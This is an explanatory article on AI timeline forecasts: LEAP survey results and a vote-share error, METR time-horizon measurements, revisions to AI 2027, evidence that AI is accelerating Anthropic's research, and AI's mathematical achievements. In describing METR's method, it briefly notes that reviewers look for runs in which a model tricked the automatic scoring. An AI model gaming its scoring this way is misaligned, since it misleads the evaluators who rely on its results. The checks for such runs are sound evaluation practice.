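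Wave 8 repeated only one question from the first wave, so it doesn't show whether the experts' expected dates for AGI are changing. The question was about AI's effect on society by 2040, and the experts answered it on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

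Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. In the first wave, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level. By Wave 8 they most often chose "technology of the century", and the share of experts choosing it had also grown, from 38% to 53%.

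Newcomers cannot have caused the rise, because these are the same people. The rise is still modest. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level. The 264 are only about two-thirds of the original experts and superforecasters, and people whose interest in AI was growing may have been more likely to stay.

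The panel's next two waves included no question about when AGI would arrive. Wave 10, which closed on 7 July, covered the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a Wave 10 forecast that helps to interpret the earlier ones. Panellists had to suppose that by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Even then, the median expert expected advanced economies to be growing by only 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% recently, and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. Many of these experts evidently think that very capable AI could arrive soon without transforming the economy within twenty years. The panel's AGI dates come from spring 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and the mathematical results of the autumn.

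### Vote shares reported as probabilities

In its first wave, LEAP gave panellists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI up to 2030. In the rapid version, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for actual progress. The average expert's figure for rapid progress was 23%, which the white paper misreported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

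A share of votes is not a probability. A pollster may expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake, and the pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out what it does to the numbers. The report had confused three different questions:

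- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

An expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely might expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share choosing "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. According to titotal, the institute scores this question by squared error, so the expert gets the best expected score by answering 36%, even though they believe the probability is 23%. If the institute scored by absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the share expected in the more likely case.

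Working backwards from the published figure of 23%, if experts answered the literal question and held these views about the panel, they thought rapid progress only about 4% likely. If they expected just 10% of the panel to choose "rapid" wrongly, they thought it about 16% likely. However, nobody can now tell which question each person answered. One superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread the question, and titotal thinks many others probably did too, since it was three and a half pages long.

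The institute corrected both its paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The text now reads that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely matches the rapid description. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the paper, defended the design on the grounds that a question about votes can be scored even if people in 2030 disagree about whether progress was rapid. Karger also said that the error had no large effect on the paper's five main findings, each of which had other support. titotal accepts this, and recommends asking for the plain probability first and adding questions about the panel's votes for scoring. That would take the panellists a little more time and would show both what they believe and how well they predict one another.

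Bouchard also objected to the description of slow progress, in which household robots load dishwashers by 2030. Metaculus users, who are generally optimistic about AI, didn't expect reliable household robots until mid-2032. Anyone who expected less than "slow" progress still had to forecast votes for the three options, and such an ambitious slow option may have made the faster ones seem more reasonable.

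The Wave 8 question about AGI also depends on a vote, but it asks for the *probability* that a majority will agree. The answer still mixes a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. An expert who is sure that AGI will arrive by 2060, but who expects colleagues to keep arguing over the definition, should give a figure below 100%. Scoring is also a problem, because the institute planned LEAP as a three-year project. Unless someone extends it, there will be no panel to vote in 2050.

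### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

Around the start of 2025, 421 people took part in a survey by the website AI Digest, predicting how far AI would get by the end of that year. Those forecasts can now be checked. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most participants came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a representative sample of experts. About three-quarters reported some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of all participants expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

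The benchmark questions were about skills useful in AI research. The scores below are percentages, except on RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of human experts. The first column of figures includes the results of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
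| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 71.7 | 88 | 80.9 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35 | 62 | 82 |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24 | 40 | 40.7 |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, though the RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and other leading models might have scored higher. Epoch AI describes the OSWorld forecast as fairly close, but a later correction raised that result from 66.3 to 72.6, which made the error larger. The Cybench forecast was the least accurate, at 20 points too low. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing scores that would make their models look dangerous.

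The participants did much worse on revenue. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the current rate of sales, scaled up to a full year) to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's sales in August 2024. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

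The forecasters underestimated how much customers would pay for AI, but they overestimated how much it worried the public. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, and the actual figure was about 0.6%.

### From one-year forecasts to AGI dates

In the AI Digest survey, participants who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Those who expected it later did slightly better, by a margin that could be chance. The accuracy of these one-year forecasts therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's AGI dates.

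The effect on a reader's beliefs can be written as a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the results if AGI is near ÷ probability of the results if AGI is far)

If both camps gave the year's results about the same probability, the ratio of those probabilities is close to 1, and the odds that AGI is near hardly change. Even if the results were 1.2 times as likely on the view that AGI is near, a reader who started at 50–50 would move only to about 55–45.

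Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about AGI by decades. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario whose median forecast for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. Erdil could accept a perfect score on RE-Bench without changing his forecast, because the benchmark consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once.

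Consistent errors in one direction are more informative, and several forecasts by LEAP's members have been too low. Todd, a panel member, reports that the superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd forecast that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. That was well above every group's average, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. However, most panellists were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment.

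These errors are a reason to expect test and sales targets to be met sooner than the panel predicts. They are weaker evidence against its date of 2050, since LEAP's AGI must cover every office occupation, and the panel was right that employment would change slowly. Choosing forecasters for their past accuracy doesn't settle when AGI will arrive either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were about as accurate as the subject experts on 38 short-range questions. 80,000 Hours warns that skill at predicting the next election or the next quarter may not carry over to something as distant and unfamiliar as AGI.

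Short-range questions on which the two camps strongly disagree would provide better evidence. One example is whether AI will do nearly all the work of a particular office occupation by 2028. Lifland and Erdil could give very different answers, and the result would count heavily against one of them.

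## Trend models and the forecasters who use them

Lifland builds forecasts from trend models, which estimate when something measurable, such as the length of the tasks AI completes, will reach the level a milestone requires. Researchers can measure the current level and how fast it has risen, but they have to guess what level is enough. They also have to decide whether the trend will continue at the same rate, which matters more the further away the milestone is.

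### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of these models have relied on measurements by METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled person takes. METR describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses estimates.
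2. The model, running as an agent with much the same instructions and tools, tries each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

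The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 8 hours and b at 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 2-hour task, 50% on an 8-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 2 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and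 had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024. Later results have followed the faster pace.

| Model | When METR published a result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
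| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

METR changed its set of tasks in January and November 2026, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes the last figure and a doubling time of 3.6 months from a report by The Information. That figure is presumably for 50% success, METR's usual headline measure. Doubling every 3.6 months means about tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older seven-month pace. An earlier post, *METR Time Horizons*, had already put growth at tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets, but growth had not slowed by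 November 2026.

### Extending the line to eight hours

Extrapolating the trend takes one line of arithmetic:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

In May 2026 METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. Reaching a working day of 8 hours would take another 1.37 doublings. That would take 5.5 months, until late October 2026, if the horizon doubles every four months, or 9.6 months, until late February 2027, if it doubles every seven.

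LEAP's panellists forecast a date for the same mark that spring, mostly before the Mythos result came out. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

The experts' forecast for the end of 2026 was much closer to the trend. They expected the best 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, which is one doubling about every seven months. Getting from 3.4 hours to 8 takes another 1.2 doublings, yet they expected that to take at least three years. Both answers can be right only if the doubling time lengthens to about two and a half years at the start of 2027. Some panellists may have expected METR to run out of tasks long enough to test an eight-hour horizon, but otherwise the two answers are hard to reconcile. The December forecast was also too cautious, because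 Mythos came within 20 minutes of 3.4 hours in May.

Models were probably near the eight-hour mark by November. In early 2026 the longest 50% horizon was 12 hours, about eight times the longest 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. At a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a working week, the 80% horizon would be 5 hours if the same ratio holds, or 10 hours if the ratio is only four, as in the example above.

### From tidy software tasks to all work

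METR's measurements have become less precise as models have improved, because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that even its newly enlarged set had few such tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May that results above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these abilities as getting harder to measure.

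The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error would shift all the models together and leave the slope unchanged. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would move a forecast by about five months at the four-month pace. The slope could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, because the long tasks would then be harder than their recorded times suggest.

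The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth was less impressive than it looked, but this doesn't explain the growth since o3, which has all been above 30 minutes.

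The larger objection is that METR's tasks differ from most real work. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and the people METR times have never seen the project before. An employee who knows the project would often finish sooner, so an eight-hour horizon is less than a day of that employee's work. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

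A model's horizon seems to depend heavily on how easily its answers can be checked. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that, compared with METR's set, horizons were about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and a third to a half as long on tasks picked at random from AI companies' work. By those ratios, a model with a 10-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of about 200 hours on the easily checked tasks and three to five hours on typical company work.

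In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and general computer use, and found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. If that holds generally, a field where horizons are a hundred times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind. That is about two years if horizons double every four months, or four years if they double every seven. Even with that delay, AI would become able to do most office work in the early 2030s.

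That calculation fails if some kinds of work do not follow the same trend. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the tests of judgement in the November update. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These were only two kinds of task, and nobody yet has a trend for them. A forecaster who extends the software trend to all work assumes that such abilities will improve at a similar rate.

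### *AI 2027* and its authors' revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how an AI company might automate its own coding and research and reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by the end of 2027. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later, such as Lifland's of 2030 for a superhuman coder. Many readers still took the scenario as a forecast that superintelligence would arrive in 2027.

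Their dates moved later during 2025. Lifland says his median for AGI was about 2031 at the start of the year, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. 80,000 Hours attributes part of this shift to a mistake in the forecasters' first model, which did not account for improvements to AI getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Correcting it added one to two years.

Reasoning models made other forecasters more cautious. Companies had hoped that training these models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, would also make them good at untidy tasks such as organising an event, but it mostly didn't. More than two-thirds of their improvement seemed to come from giving them longer to think. Companies could raise thinking time from almost nothing to a minute per question, but the world did not have enough chips to repeat that increase several times.

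After news articles misdescribed the change early in 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their medians had moved gradually. The project uses several milestones, which are easy to confuse. An *automated coder* replaces a company's software engineers. A *superhuman AI researcher* also replaces its researchers, so that the company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and this is what the authors mean by AGI.

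| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In April the AI Futures Project gave several reasons for moving its forecast dates earlier. New models had stayed on the fast trend, so Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, after being impressed by Opus 4.6. That change, based on judgement rather than measurement, removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at a doubling time of four months.

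Even the lower requirement is far above anything METR has measured. Going from Mythos's 3.1 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 9.3 doublings, which at four months each would take until mid-2029. The project's model gives an earlier date because it allows the doublings to speed up. People disagree strongly about how much speedup to assume, and nobody knows whether any particular horizon is enough to replace a team of engineers. The AI Futures Project acknowledged both problems in August and added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up their programmers.

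The uplift method, in its simplest form, assumes that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a requirement of 20 for an automated coder:

- the extra speed has to grow from 2 − 1 = 1 to 20 − 1 = 19
- log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 4.25 doublings
- 4.25 × 5 months = 21 months, or about May 2028

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey, while a METR study measured only 1.04 to 1.2. The METR estimate is probably too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With a starting figure of 1.04, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

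Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and say they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Lifland added time for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Readers of the AI Futures Project's August post pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts still differed as much as before, even though the two share a model and most of their evidence. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

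Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also check their *AI 2027* scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. By August the estimate was 70–90%. At 75% of the scenario's speed, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Progress varied widely by category. Revenue and benchmark scores were close to the scenario, while AI's contribution to research was well behind it.

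### Other forecasters who changed their dates

The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates in step with the rest of the field. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, collects dates from people who had published at least two. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025 several moved theirs later, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The definitions differed, but each person is compared mainly with their own earlier answer, so new forecasters joining can't have caused the change, as they might have on Metaculus.

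The forecasters' agreement on the direction is weaker evidence than fifteen independent judgements would be, because they read one another's work and were reacting to the same few models. FutureSearch's author makes the related point that a good forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. A forecaster who expects to move their forecast earlier again next quarter should move it now.

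On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. In March, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The working-week figure in November is close to the top of Cotra's original range, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

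Greenblatt had argued in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that Anthropic's prediction was unlikely to come true. Greenblatt later changed position because AI could finish larger projects than expected when the results were easy to check. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about 4 times METR's, but found them to be about 20 times. Greenblatt therefore forecast faster progress in 2026, partly because easily checked work turned out to be useful to AI companies at a lower level of general ability than Greenblatt had assumed.

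Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, have been among the forecasters in this group with later timelines. Besiroglu was one of the few whose forecast moved later between 2023 and 2025. Erdil argues that tidy tasks with quick feedback reveal little about real research. His argument fits METR's finding on judgement better than it fits the growth in time horizons. It would be weaker if AI were already speeding up real research, as most of the shortest timelines claim.

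### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI helps researchers improve AI, and the improved AI helps them more, progress could accelerate without any new idea from people. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for evidence of this. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

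Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

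When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. This could mean that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Outsiders can't fully check the case. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep useful information from competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

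Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that doubling the overall speed of progress requires a much greater speed-up of the researchers:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods, and AI-assisted researchers speed up only the methods. If each normally contributes half, doubling the total while computing power grows as before means that methods must improve three times as fast. Cotra's range is two to three times, which allows for doubt about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.
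2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of researchers' work. A two- to threefold increase in discovery therefore needs four to nine times as much work.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. But Cotra's result depends heavily on the square root, which gives researchers' work and experiments equal weight. If researchers' work counted for 70% and experiments for 30%, improving methods 2.5 times as fast would take 3.7 times the work instead of 6.25. In August the AI Futures Project cited a much lower private estimate by Greenblatt, of 1.7 times for all AI research work. Either the speed-up grew greatly in a few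 months, or Cotra's calculation overstates it, or progress has not doubled.

The amount of code companies produce is inconclusive evidence. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies researchers were getting more than twice as much done, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

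The share of code that AI writes is no better a guide. 80,000 Hours points out that a company where AI writes 90–95% of the code could still be progressing at its old speed. It may need that help just to keep pace as improvements get harder to find. Programming is also only one part of AI research, so even if it became instant and free, the remaining work would soon limit progress. METR avoided both problems in its assessment of Anthropic by measuring how fast the models' scores rose rather than how much code the company produced.

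Another piece of evidence concerns *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments worth running. In August the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's model Opus 5 matched human experts on research tasks with checkable results. Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste is improving because of these results.

This result is more direct evidence on the question than counts of code are, because a company that automates only its programming still needs people to choose the experiments. But it covers only tasks with checkable answers. Models failed METR's test of designing evaluations, which required them to decide what was worth measuring. AI may now be good at pursuing a research goal but still poor at choosing one. If so, it could greatly speed up research while people set the direction, but the company would still prefer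 to keep its researchers.

### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. The new estimate also put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of *AI 2027*, though in August it had been one of the measures furthest behind.

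All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The methods they used give a range of dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
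| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research work that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date and needs the most caution. The project's model simulates many futures with different assumptions, and the authors kept only those in which AI was already speeding up progress at least as much as METR's estimate implies. The few that remained were extreme cases when they built the model, and a model that gave the observed result so little chance may be wrong in other ways. When the authors also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. They published quickly because they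 considered the subject urgent, and warned that there might be errors.

Most of the methods also depend on data from one company. If the 1.4-fold acceleration across all developers is more accurate, and AI causes 80% of it, the speed-up due to AI is only about 1.3-fold. That would be much closer to what the August model predicted and would justify a smaller revision. Cotra, by contrast, went further than the AI Futures Project, noting that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration keeps compounding. Both forecasts should be easy to check. If Anthropic's index is still rising at its present rate in late 2027, that will be serious evidence against the claim that acceleration feeds on itself.

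### How long computing power can keep growing

Researchers who work ten times faster still need computers to test their ideas. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027* in February, they expected slower growth in both the computing power used for training and the number of researchers. Progress would then slow unless AI's own contribution to research made up the difference.

Electricity is one limit on how many chips companies can run. For *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel about the capacity of the world's largest class of data centres, which was 36 gigawatts in 2024. The median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, or growth of about 17% a year. These centres are also used for much besides AI, so AI's electricity use can grow faster than the total, but only until AI accounts for most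 of it.

80,000 Hours therefore regards 2028 to 2032 as a decisive period. Until then, AI companies can keep expanding by drawing chips, electricity and technical staff away from other industries. By about 2032, at current rates of growth, there will be little left to draw on, and training a single model at the next scale could cost $1 trillion or more. Investors may refuse to fund this unless AI is already replacing workers on a large scale. Progress would then depend on how fast companies can build new chip factories, so a forecaster can reasonably give AGI a high chance of arriving by 2032 and a much lower chance in each later year.

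## What AI has achieved in mathematics

Greenblatt found that AI agents handle much longer tasks when the results are easy to check. This applies above all to mathematics, where a computer can check a complete proof. In September 2024 the best language models had only just become good at school competitions. In November 2026 a mathematician working with a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann had posed in 1859. The tasks became different in kind as well as harder, because competition problems have known answers, while an open problem may not be solvable by any existing method.

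### From school competitions to the Olympiad

Strong secondary-school students have three hours to solve the fifteen problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so marking takes no judgement. In OpenAI's September 2024 comparison, GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, solved about 12% of that year's problems, and o1, the company's first reasoning model, solved 74% at the first attempt.

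The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is harder. Contestants must write full proofs for six problems over two days, and human markers grade every line. Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, but people first had to translate the problems into the programming language Lean, and the computers took up to three days on some of them. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the students' time limit.

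International Mathematical Olympiad problems need only school-level knowledge, and their setters choose them so that a gifted teenager can solve one in an hour or two. A research problem often takes months, and the person working on it doesn't know in advance whether a solution exists.

### FrontierMath and First Proof

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 to test more advanced knowledge. Mathematicians wrote new problems for it, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Each has a definite answer, such as a very large number, that a computer can check. Epoch AI later added a separate, harder set called Tier 4.

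| When | Set of problems | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Original set | 2% |
| December 2024 | Original set | About 25% |
| July 2025 | Tier 4 | About 5% |
| End of 2025 | Original set | 41% |
| September 2026 | Tier 4, revised | 97.6% |

GPT-6 Astra achieved the last score, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

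OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to almost all of the questions. Epoch AI disclosed this only after OpenAI's o3 set the record in December 2024, and later apologised. The access could have inflated OpenAI's scores, but this concern matters less now that AI has solved open problems, whose answers nobody could have leaked.

A model can also reach a correct FrontierMath answer by spotting a pattern it can't prove. First Proof, a test that eleven mathematicians set in February 2026, ruled this out by requiring proofs. They posted ten questions from their own unpublished research, with encrypted answers that they revealed about a week later. Unreleased systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved roughly half. Marking was difficult because only a few specialists could judge each proof, and OpenAI at first believed one of its wrong proofs was right.

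### The first open problems

The First Proof mathematicians had already answered their own questions. Epoch AI compiled a list of 14 problems that nobody had solved. None is on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. GPT-5.4 produced the first solution to a problem on Epoch's list, a question about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) from the lowest category, "moderately interesting".

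Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates the real turning point to the middle of May 2026. That month an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit-distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had made in 1946. The conjecture concerns n points on a flat surface, and asks how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The extra part of the exponent, c/log log n, shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős believed that no arrangement could do essentially better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. However small δ is, a fixed extra exponent eventually beats a shrinking one.

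In August OpenAI published ten more results together. The same month, in a rare account of a failure, Anthropic said that an unreleased version of its model Claude had been unable to prove the Riemann hypothesis when Jarred Sumner asked it to, but had produced a new result on a related question in the attempt. The paper, which lists Claude (2026) as its author, credits Sumner with guiding the investigation. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge, then studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Alpöge released a proof just over three months later.

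### What it means to check a proof in Lean

The largest results of the autumn all came with proofs in Lean. Mathematicians normally write proofs for one another and skip steps that a trained reader can fill in. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a *formal proof* as one in which every step is checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

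Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, introduces Lean with about the smallest theorem there is:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

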